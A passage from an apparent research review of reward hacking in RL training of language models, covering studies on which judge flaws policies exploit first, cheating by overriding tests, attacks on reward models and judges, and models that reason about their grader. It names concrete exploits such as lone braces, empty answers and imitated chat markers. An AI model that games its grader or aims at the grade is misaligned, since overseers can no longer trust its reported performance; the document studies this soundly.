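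Seeding so many patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two patterns each, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. Take an appeal to authority, which the policy wrote 2.16% of the time and the judge accepted on 61% of problems, and an unsupported explanation, with a propensity of 0.39% and a false-positive rate of 90%. With 256 responses per step, the expected numbers of rewarded samples are

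256 × 0.0216 × 0.61 = 3.37 and 256 × 0.0039 × 0.90 = 0.90.

In the second run in the table, the explanation fools the judge more easily, but the appeal to authority should earn almost four times as many rewards. The policy exploited the appeal to authority first, at step 50.

| Patterns | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded samples per step | Exploited first | Exploited later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
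| Appeal to authority; unsupported explanation | 2.13%; 0.59% | 61%; 90% | 3.33; 1.35 | Authority, step 60 | None |
| The same pair, second run | 2.16%; 0.39% | 61%; 90% | 3.37; 0.89 | Authority, step 50 | Explanation, step 70 |
| Stray symbol; reasoning opener | 2.46%; 0.66% | 69%; 86% | 4.33; 1.46 | Symbol, step 40 | Opener, step 50 |
| The same pair, second run | 2.58%; 0.56% | 69%; 86% | 4.55; 1.24 | Symbol, step 40 | Opener, step 170 |
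| Unsupported explanation; imitation system message | 1.40%; 1.87% | 90%; 30% | 3.23; 1.43 | Explanation, step 60 | None |
| The same pair, second run | 1.59%; 2.02% | 90%; 30% | 3.66; 1.55 | Explanation, step 50 | None |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs, and Lyu and colleagues had recorded these predictions before training. In four further runs, they made the training program reject one pattern by rule. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Blocking a pattern that had been exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy exploited another pattern instead.

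These results come from one small policy, one type of mathematics problem and runs of 300 steps. The method also needs a list of patterns to look for, and a larger policy might find one that nobody had listed. But testing for a known pattern takes little compute. If the pattern is absent from 4,000 sampled responses, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, which in these runs meant at most 0.19 rewarded samples per step, a tenth of the threshold.

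### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, some patterns had as many as 9.4 expected rewarded samples per step and still did not spread.

The reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses early in training, so a rewarded response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Most of this gap would remain without the division by the standard deviation, because subtracting the group's mean reward already lowers a response's advantage when other responses in the group are also rewarded.

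A pattern also loses from the attempts that the judge rejects. If the judge accepts a share q₀ of the policy's responses overall, the pattern's average advantage is about

(FPR − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)).

For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61%, the average advantage is +0.98 when q₀ is 21% but −0.06 when q₀ is 64%. On the easy problems, training would slowly make that pattern rarer, because an honest attempt is more likely to pass. Lyu and colleagues got slightly better predictions from this average advantage multiplied by propensity than from exposure, with an AUROC of 0.993. They caution that their hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

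Developers often choose problems near the limit of a policy's ability because easy ones teach it little. A rare exploit is most valuable on these harder problems.

### Takeovers later in training

Exposure describes the starting policy, and it predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits. In six runs the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first winner had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. The later winners had started with only 0.89 to 1.46 expected rewarded samples per step, less than any first winner needed.

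The group average explains the change. At the start of the second run in the table, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses, so both patterns had a positive advantage and the more common one spread first. Once the appeal to authority filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached that pattern's own rate of 61%, and its average advantage approached zero. The unsupported explanation, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, still had an average advantage of about +0.6. From then on, the false-positive rate mattered more than the initial propensity.

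This suggests that longer runs drift toward the worst flaw. Geodesic's toy model has the same tendency, and when it follows the exact gradient, it always ends at the response with the highest reward. In one example, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and earns an average reward of 0.8, while a hack always earns 1. If the hack starts out rare, the policy learns honest work first, but with enough training it switches to the hack. The growth formula implies that the switch takes about five times as long as it would if honest attempts always failed, because the hack's advantage is 0.2 instead of 1.

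But the exact gradient includes every response, however rare, whereas a policy that learns from samples can lose a response altogether. In the first run in the table, the unsupported explanation started out more common than in the second, yet it disappeared from the policy's outputs while the appeal to authority remained. The policy therefore drifts at most toward the highest-scoring response it still samples, which may also be an honest solution if the policy has learned one that the judge reliably accepts.

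Long training tends to narrow the range of responses a policy samples. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of responses that training updates strengthen or weaken together. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, common training methods concentrate almost all the probability for a question on one strategy. A fixed KL penalty does not always prevent this. In their experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed under five training methods, two of which penalized distance from a reference policy. If exploits behave like these strategies, a policy that concentrates on one exploit may stop sampling the others before it can learn to favor a higher-scoring one. Methods that keep responses varied might prevent the collapse, but they would also leave the policy able to find more of the evaluator's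 flaws.

A longer run also gives rare patterns more time. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve to the onset times of their first winners. With one expected rewarded sample per step, the curve puts the start of exploitation at about step 281. With 0.03, the unseeded policy's maximum, it puts the start after more than 10,000 steps, several times the 2,300 that Olmo 3's developers reported. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data and could be wrong in either direction, since a rare pattern may die out between rewards or a chance success may give it an early start.

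### When exploitation becomes dominant

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when hacking takes over rather than which hack the policy learns. They recorded 325 runs, under 33 combinations of settings, in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In most of the runs, the policy could earn full reward by supplying its own test function in place of the real one. In the rest, it could write code that worked only on the examples shown in the problem. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks.

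The initial hacking rate did not determine when the onset occurred. Some policies that hacked more at the start reached it later, and the same starting policy could reach it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. The timing also differed between runs with identical settings.

More responses per problem made hacking dominant sooner. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance that a rare hack turns up among more samples. Group normalization should add to the effect. If only one response in a group of G earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is √(G − 1). Averaging over the group divides that response's contribution by G, but a rare hack is also about G times as likely to appear in the group as in a single response. The hack's expected effect on the policy is therefore still proportional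 to √(G − 1), so going from 16 responses to 64 about doubles it.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues seem to report the opposite. In their experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned the rare action in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256. But they gave every run 102,400 attempts, so larger groups meant fewer problems, and a run with groups of 256 had only 400. If the lock changed in 5% of those problems, as it did for the reliable rules, switching could win in only about 20 groups. Deng and colleagues kept the number of problems per step the same as they enlarged the groups, which can only raise the number of groups that contain a success.

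Hacking also started earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems then come late, when fewer correct solutions compete with the hacks. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found about difficulty.

To predict the onset, they built a simulator that represents each problem by its probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It repeatedly samples responses and adjusts the probabilities for all problems, using effects learned from earlier runs. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for eight settings of the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs with the same settings had an error of 23.5%. One setting had zero error in both figures, probably because no run with it reached the onset before training ended. Without that setting, the errors are 12.9% and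 26.9%. Four problem orders that they chose with the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four baseline orders.

These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a run with fixed training settings. Deng and colleagues varied the settings and counted all hacks together, so their results reveal little about which hack a policy learns. Exposure helps to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, while the settings strongly affect when that happens. The level of 1.92 rewarded samples per step is specific to one combination of group size, learning rate and problem difficulty. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction by adding known biases, such as a preference for self-praise, to LLM judges and measuring separately how easily a policy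 discovers each bias and how far it can exploit it.

Exposure explains one observation from *SimHack* less well. Among responses that passed only the visible examples, ordinary faulty programs were much more common than programs with the expected outputs written into them, yet programs of the second kind eventually dominated training. Both kinds earned the reward, so exposure would favour the faulty programs. Writing in the expected outputs probably came to dominate because it works on almost any problem, so each success makes the policy more likely to do it on other problems, whereas a fault that happens to pass on one problem doesn't help on the next. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues seeded can all serve as an answer to any problem, so their experiment could not reveal this difference.

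### Policies that need an example first

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which most policies did not find the exploit on their own. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy returned both a solution file and the test file that checked it, so it could earn the reward by weakening the test or changing the problem. A separate check of the arithmetic gave the true reward.

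Of eight models trained with GRPO alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The others, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at the actual task. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still hardly cheated after fine-tuning, but it learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and cheated 96% of the time in the final evaluation. When the researchers reran the experiment without the cheating solutions in the fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero.

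The examples also affected how the policy cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its own exploit, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the test. The reward was the same for both, so the difference probably reflects what each policy was already likely to write.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. All three small models started cheating later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and all versions ended up cheating about 80% of the time. For the two Qwen models, the 5% version also levelled off at a lower rate of cheating within the run. Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest throughout training even after fine-tuning on cheating examples, so propensity was not the only factor.

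### Exploration beyond the base policy

If policy training mostly makes existing responses more common, developers could find most of the reachable exploits by sampling the base policy many times. This search would miss some exploits if long training produces responses that the base policy almost never gives. Researchers have studied whether training produces such responses mainly by looking at correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

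Many studies of reinforcement learning use pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could already produce the reasoning of their trained versions, and that the range of questions a model could solve often shrank during training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to models finishing their answers more often and being right more reliably. In a random sample of reasoning steps that seemed new after training, nine of the ten that a human confirmed also appeared among the base model's responses.

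*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a contrasting argument from the developers of ProRL, a method for prolonged training. They argued that it lets a model solve problems that the base model could not solve however often they sampled it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The newer one solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Most of the gains were outside mathematics. On a graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the base and trained models both solved every question. When the researchers followed another model through 300 steps of training, some early gains disappeared by the end.

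So the evidence supports both a small expansion and a larger loss. As Wu and colleagues explain, the boundary depends partly on how many samples are drawn, because a language model normally gives every finite response some probability above zero. If the base model fails 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1 in 2,700, but it could easily be 1 in 100,000. A training run that draws millions of samples may still find a solution that rare, or an equally rare exploit.

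To reach still rarer solutions, a policy seems to need intermediate steps that earn their own reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary training learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a policy past its base model's limits. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides by asking whether a base model has the component skills for a task and whether it ever combines them into a full solution. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved only models that already reached some complete solutions. Models that had the skills but did not combine them first needed examples of the combination, and then reinforcement learning produced large gains.

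Evaluators differ in how many such intermediate steps they provide. A judge that answers only YES or NO gives a policy no credit for coming close to an exploit, so the policy has to sample the whole exploit by chance or learn it from easier prompts. A reward model with a continuous score can reward each small move toward a response that it overrates, which may be how the earlier gibberish attack succeeded using only scores. With such a model, samples from the base policy may show where an exploit begins but not how far training can take it.

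## Gradient attack and ordinary training compared by experiment

Tiwari and colleagues tested the same evaluators with a gradient attack and with ordinary training, and for one evaluator the attack did not reveal the worst that training could do. They write that their attack "establishes worst-case bounds", which assumes that gradients make an attacker a stronger searcher than a policy. If that always held, an evaluator that survived the attack would be safe to train against.

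### Process reward models under increasing pressure

The evaluators were three process reward models, two from Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and one from Qwen with 7 billion. Each scores every step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1. The reward is the last step's score for Skywork's models and the lowest step score for Qwen's.

In the first test, which involved no search, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit existing solutions or their questions and measured how the two larger models' scores changed. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made the reasoning wrong or irrelevant.

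| Edit | Average change, Qwen-7B | Average change, Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Judging by these averages, Qwen's model is the better evaluator. It almost ignores wording and lowers the score more for each kind of error. (The paper's main text describes Skywork's model as better at noticing a replaced question, which the averages do not support.)

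The second test used gradients to search for extra tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The same tokens had to work for all eight solutions. Because gradients require quantities that can change continuously, the search began by treating each extra token as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. It adjusted the weights for 1,000 iterations, while a growing penalty on mixed weights pushed each blend toward a single token. Tiwari and colleagues then added the resulting tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition.

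| Evaluator | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, before and after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305; 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320; 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287; 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model gave flawed solutions nearly the maximum score, and the attack worked almost as well on solutions the search had never used. The larger Skywork model's scores changed only a little. Qwen's model gave lower scores with the added tokens than without them, and Tiwari and colleagues write that it "resists optimization entirely".

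For the third test, they trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on the 30 problems from the 2024 competition, using the evaluator's score as the only reward. Against Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem solved. Against Qwen's model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had collapsed into the contentless opening sentence quoted at the start. Qwen's model had done best of the evaluators in the first two tests, but it failed most completely in training. They did not train a policy against Skywork-7B, so the experiment cannot show whether that model's partial resistance to the attack would have helped.

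### Why the attack set no limit on training

The attack and the policy could change different things. The attack took a flawed solution as given and could only add tokens to it. Qwen's reward is the lowest step score,

R = min(r₁, …, rₙ),

so while the flawed step remains, R cannot exceed the score of that step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, then R is 0.2, and raising the first and third scores to 1 changes nothing. The added tokens came before the solution, because Qwen's model looks for the first error and ignores what follows it. They could therefore affect how the model scored the flawed step, but they had to do this for eight different solutions at once. The policy had a much easier way to a high score. It wrote the whole response itself, so it could leave out every step that might be wrong.

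The same reasoning applies to any attack. Write A for the set of responses that an attack is able to construct. Then

score found by the attack ≤ max over y in A of r(x, y) ≤ max over all y of r(x, y).

The worst case is at least as bad as what a successful attack finds. If an attack fails, that proves nothing about responses outside A, and little about those inside A unless the search was thorough. For Qwen's model, the attack reached 0.437 but the policy obtained 1.0, so the true maximum was at least 1.0.

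The search may not have been thorough even within A. With one added token it ended at 0.355, though the same solutions scored 0.658 with nothing added. A harmless token, such as a line break, would presumably have kept the score close to 0.658, and a program could have found it by trying every token in the vocabulary. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the resistance to the use of the lowest step score, but a weak optimizer would have produced the same numbers.

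Skywork's models were easier to attack in one respect, because their reward is the score of the last step and the attack appended its tokens there. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter model was scored in the same way and its reward hardly changed.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance, because eight solutions are a small sample. Without added tokens, Qwen's average was 0.658 on one set of eight and 0.287 on the other. The policy was also too small to solve more than a few of these difficult problems, so it could gain hardly any extra reward through honest work. As shown earlier, training tends to exploit the evaluator's errors when honest attempts differ little in quality. A stronger policy might have gained some of its reward by solving problems. But the sentence that received the maximum score from Qwen's model would still have received it,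 so the policy would still have had an incentive to use that sentence on any problem it found hard.

### The share of the gain that came from style

The policy trained against Skywork-1.5B kept writing long solutions, so it was less obvious what had earned the reward. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues took its solutions to the 2025 problems and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded versions 0.472. The part of the gain that rewording removed is

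(0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169/0.395 = 43%.

They attribute this part to style. The remaining 57% survived the rewording, but much of it probably came from elaborate reasoning that the evaluator overrated, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. They did not report a score for reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording lowers any solution's score somewhat, the true share of style is below 43%.

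The first test suggests that this correction would be small, since rewording had lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02. The drop of 0.169 is much larger, which may be partly because the two figures come from models of different sizes. The first test also used ordinary solutions, whose wording nobody had selected for its effect on the score, whereas many steps of training had favored wording that the evaluator scored highly. An evaluator can be insensitive to style on average and still strongly overrate a particular style, and a policy that samples that style will tend toward it.

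### Training against imitations of a stronger judge

These policies ended up giving answers that a check against the known solutions would immediately expose. Liu and colleagues studied a harder case, open-ended requests with no answer to check. They used gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality, had it grade about 164,000 responses, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades.

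Non-reasoning judges learned to give a grade immediately, while reasoning judges learned to write out their reasoning before grading. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then rewarded through reinforcement learning for matching its grades. Liu and colleagues trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Each step used at least 1,024 responses, so a full run used at least 1.2 million responses, 16 times as many as each run by Lyu and colleagues.

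Policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum grade of 9 from the judge they were trained on, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, though with larger judges the decline came later and from a higher peak. The KL penalties mentioned earlier did not prevent the hacking either, but Liu and colleagues tested them only with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so this result does not extend to the reasoning judges.

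When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then steeply. A run stopped at step 500 would have missed the steep rise. These runs looked like successes by the usual test for reward hacking, which compares the training judge with a better one. The researchers had to read the responses to find that the Llama policy had learned the stock refusal described earlier. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected used it.

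A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses did not predict which kind of failure would follow. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policy's grades from gpt-oss-120b late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, non-reasoning, given gpt-oss-120b's grading criteria | 89.7 | Fall |
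| 4B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stay low or fall |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Rise steeply |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stay low or fall |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Rise steeply |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to responses that gpt-oss-120b also graded highly. This is probably because a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so the policy could find gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses without ever receiving a score from it. This resembles a transfer attack in computer security, in which an attacker practises on a substitute model and uses the result against the real target. Judges trained on shorter reasoning seem to have copied fewer of these weaknesses.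 Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning of about 43 and about 200 tokens. Policies trained against the 43-token judge reached high grades from it sooner but suffered more from ordinary reward hacking. On average, policies trained against either judge got lower grades from gpt-oss-120b than those trained against the original judge, which used about 980 tokens. Training against a reasoning judge with only 1.7 billion parameters also led to declining grades from gpt-oss-120b, though the decline was less severe than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

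The strategy was hard to block by instructing the judge. The judge's prompt already marked where the response began and ended, and included an instruction to grade responses very low if they were crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format and structure, added rules against this particular strategy, and put rules in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b was trained to prioritize. The model still failed to detect the strategy. The researchers tested the revised prompts on responses from a finished policy and did not train a new policy against them, so the test was easier than judging during training would be.

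The strategy also misled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares two responses instead of grading one and the requests differ from those in training. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing subset, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, and 39.1% on a subset of difficult requests that includes software and mathematics problems. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same subsets. It had learned to write responses that led GPT-4.1 to judge as though the user had asked for things that only those responses supplied.

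This is strong evidence that policy search is powerful enough to matter. An 8-billion-parameter model, without access to the judge's gradients or any instruction to attack, found a strategy that worked on much stronger judges and that its developers could not remove by rewriting the prompt. The experiment did not include a gradient attack on the same judges, so it cannot show which search is stronger. A gradient search against the 4-billion-parameter judge might have found strings that scored even higher on that judge, but nothing in the search would have particularly favored readable text that also worked on GPT-4.1.

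The policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level, even with the same judges and training method. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference. This counts against treating the policy as a worst-case adversary, since a judge's largest error does not depend on which policy is trained on it. The result also fits the idea that the flaw a policy finds depends on what it already tends to write.

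### Other evaluators tested both ways

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) argue in *AdvJudge-Zero* that gradient attacks look for the wrong kind of string, because the strings they find have a perplexity between a million and 100 million. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of a string's token probabilities. Ten tokens with a perplexity of a million therefore have a combined probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so a policy would never sample them. The criticism does not apply to every gradient attack. The tokens that worked on Skywork-1.5B were mostly formatting and ordinary connectives such as "Therefore", which policies write all the time, although a run of 100 of them may still be improbable.

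Li and colleagues' own search uses no gradients. It takes a language model's likely continuations at the point where an answer belongs, up to seven tokens long, and keeps those that change a judge's verdict from No to Yes. These strings have perplexities between 1 and 100. Li and colleagues tested them on six general-purpose judges and four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the judge accepted strings in place of the whole answer on more than 90% of problems. When the strings were instead appended to an ordinary wrong solution, the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23%. The judges were the same, so the large difference came mostly from what the attack was allowed to replace.

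Even the higher figure can mislead, because it counts a problem if any string in a large collection fools the judge. For Llama-3.3-70B on one set, at least one of the 936 strings succeeded on 99.85% of problems, but the best single string succeeded on only 32.7%. This difference matters because a policy gains most from a pattern that works on many problems.

Li and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against several judges for 500 steps. A run counts as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers among the run's 8,000 responses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports a similar comparison for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The attack in that paper consisted of fixed patterns that the researchers wrote, and the table gives the range over six representative ones.

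| Evaluator | Attack | Problems on which the attack succeeded | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Short strings as the whole answer | About 100% | 8 of 20 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | Same, with strings found on other models | 49% on one set, 96–99.8% on three | No collapse |
| general-verifier | Same, with strings found on other models | 0–4% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fixed patterns | 11–35% | Policy hacked it after about 450 steps |
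| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed patterns | 5–26% | No hacking |
| xVerify-3B | Fixed patterns | 0–1% | No hacking |

The attack and the training run gave opposite results for two of these evaluators. The model general-verifier writes out its reasoning before it decides. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one and then approved the solution. A string of seven tokens cannot imitate a long solution that breaks off near the end, so the attack could not find this flaw. This is the same kind of failure as with Qwen's process reward model. In the training runs, about half of all responses were wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Li and colleagues also tried ten handwritten patterns that imitated the layout of the verifier's prompt. These fooled it on 32% of problems from one set, so its low score in the main attack did not mean it was robust.

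By contrast, the small policy did not find Omni-Judge's flaw in 500 steps. The strings that fooled Omni-Judge mostly imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat transcript. The policy never wrote such markers on its own, and Omni-Judge rejected the empty and garbled answers the policy wrote instead. A larger policy or a longer run might have found the flaw.

For Qwen3-30B, the number of accepted wrong answers ranged from 25 to 5,629 across ten GSM8K runs that differed only in their random seeds. About 88% of the accepted wrong answers across the two problem sets were empty. A search for the worst input would have found the empty answer every time, because it is the shortest possible string. The policy came to rely on it in only some runs, so a developer who tests an evaluator with a single training run could easily miss a serious flaw. In three runs on the other problem set, a larger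 policy with 7 billion parameters solved more problems and exploited the judge less, but the judge still accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers per run. None of these runs collapsed by the paper's definition.

The results for the two small DeepSeek-based graders are harder to explain. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is the other model with further training for grading, and it was more accurate on ordinary answers. The policy learned to exploit this trained grader with single symbols or long gibberish, but it did not learn to exploit the original model. Yet the fixed gibberish pattern fooled the original model more often, on 20.8% of problems against 10.6%, and symbols fooled the two at similar rates, 23.6% and 29.5%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that the policy was too weak to exploit the original model. Weakness alone does not convincingly explain the difference, because an equally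 strong policy exploited the trained grader with very simple responses. Chance may have contributed, as it did with Qwen3-30B, and the particular symbols and gibberish that the policy sampled may have worked better on one grader than the fixed examples suggest.

### A reward model that fails under attack can still be useful

Successful attacks do not always predict bad training results. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model by making small edits to responses that annotators had rejected. An attack succeeded when the edited response outscored the preferred one. The search ran for up to 512 rounds of edits and scored up to 256 candidates in each, for a maximum of about 131,000 candidates per response.

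| How the search proposed edits | Success rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93.3% | 98 |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 94 |
| Plausible token swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3% | 49 |

Gradients gave the attacker little advantage. A search that used only the reward model's scores, and tried swaps that another language model rated plausible, succeeded more often than the gradient-guided search and in about half as many rounds. A policy also proposes plausible text and receives only scores, so its lack of gradients is a weak reason to expect that it won't exploit the reward model.

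Tamber and colleagues call the policy an "adaptive adversary", but their training results are less alarming than their attacks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, made by the same recipe as the smaller one they attacked, with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's in 55.5% of comparisons and the original's in 39.2%, with ties in the rest. By Gemini's judgments, training improved the policy, even though almost any thorough search could fool this kind of reward model. But those judgments are open to doubt after what happened with GPT-4.1, and the attacks were not tested on the larger reward model used in training.

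Several differences between the two searches help explain the result. The attacker started from a rejected response and had to keep most of it, so it could raise the score only by finding errors in the reward model, whereas the policy could also write better responses. The policy had four samples for each prompt at each step, while the attacker had up to 131,000 candidates for each response. An edited response also had to outscore the preferred one by only the smallest margin, which may be too little extra reward to redirect a whole training run.

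### Gradients and starting points

In image generation, a developer can train the generator directly with the reward model's gradients. Some researchers had suspected that using these gradients made reward hacking more likely than it was with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also exploited a wide range of rewards and produced unrealistic images full of visual errors.

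The policy's starting point seems to matter more than access to gradients. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56% of the starting policy's accepted answers were already wrong. With only 320 sampled responses per run, GRPO raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same change occurred in all five runs. In contrast, the strategy in Liu and colleagues' experiment was not common at the start, and the policies sampled more than 700,000 responses before their grades rose steeply.

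The attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, described earlier, shows that ordinary GRPO can find even the kind of input usually associated with gradient attacks. On the paper's two reward models, random token strings scored far below GPT-5's answers on average and beat them at most 1% of the time, so random sampling would rarely find high-scoring gibberish. Training could find it because the attack started from gibberish, some of which scored better than the rest. An ordinary policy would have to pass through many low-scoring responses to reach such strings.

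## Being trained by a grader and aiming at its grade

The policies in those experiments could exploit an evaluator without knowing that it existed. For example, a policy can learn to output a lone brace without knowing why this scores well. But a model might also work out that a grader (the usual word for the evaluator in this research) will score its response, form a belief about what the grader rewards, and write what it expects to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

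Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests as "skip". That is reward hacking, but it may be a narrow habit that involves no thought about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker may work honestly because it expects that to score best.

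### Searching within a single response

A policy with no idea of the grader finds an exploit only by happening to write it. A reward-seeker can consider several answers in its written reasoning, predict how each would score, and submit the most promising one. If c is the reasoning and y the final answer, the probability of the answer is

P(y|x) = Σ π(c|x) · π(y|x, c),

with the sum running over all possible reasoning. An answer that is extremely improbable after ordinary reasoning may be very likely after reasoning that has just identified a flaw in the grader.

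Suppose that a policy reasons about the grader in one response out of 100, and that a tenth of those responses find a working exploit. At 256 responses per step, training would reward an exploit about once every four steps. The exploits might all be different, in which case a developer who measured how often known patterns appear would miss them. But GRPO credits the reasoning along with the answer, so every success would reinforce reasoning about the grader.

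Aiming at the grade is much closer to what a deliberate attacker does than merely being trained by a grader, though a reward-seeker still has less information than a worst-case adversary. While it reasons, it can usually rely only on its own beliefs about the grader, and some of the flaws it expects will not exist. It could hardly deduce the kind of string a gradient search finds. With tools and access to the grader's code, it could do much more.

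### Turner's argument against aiming at a grade

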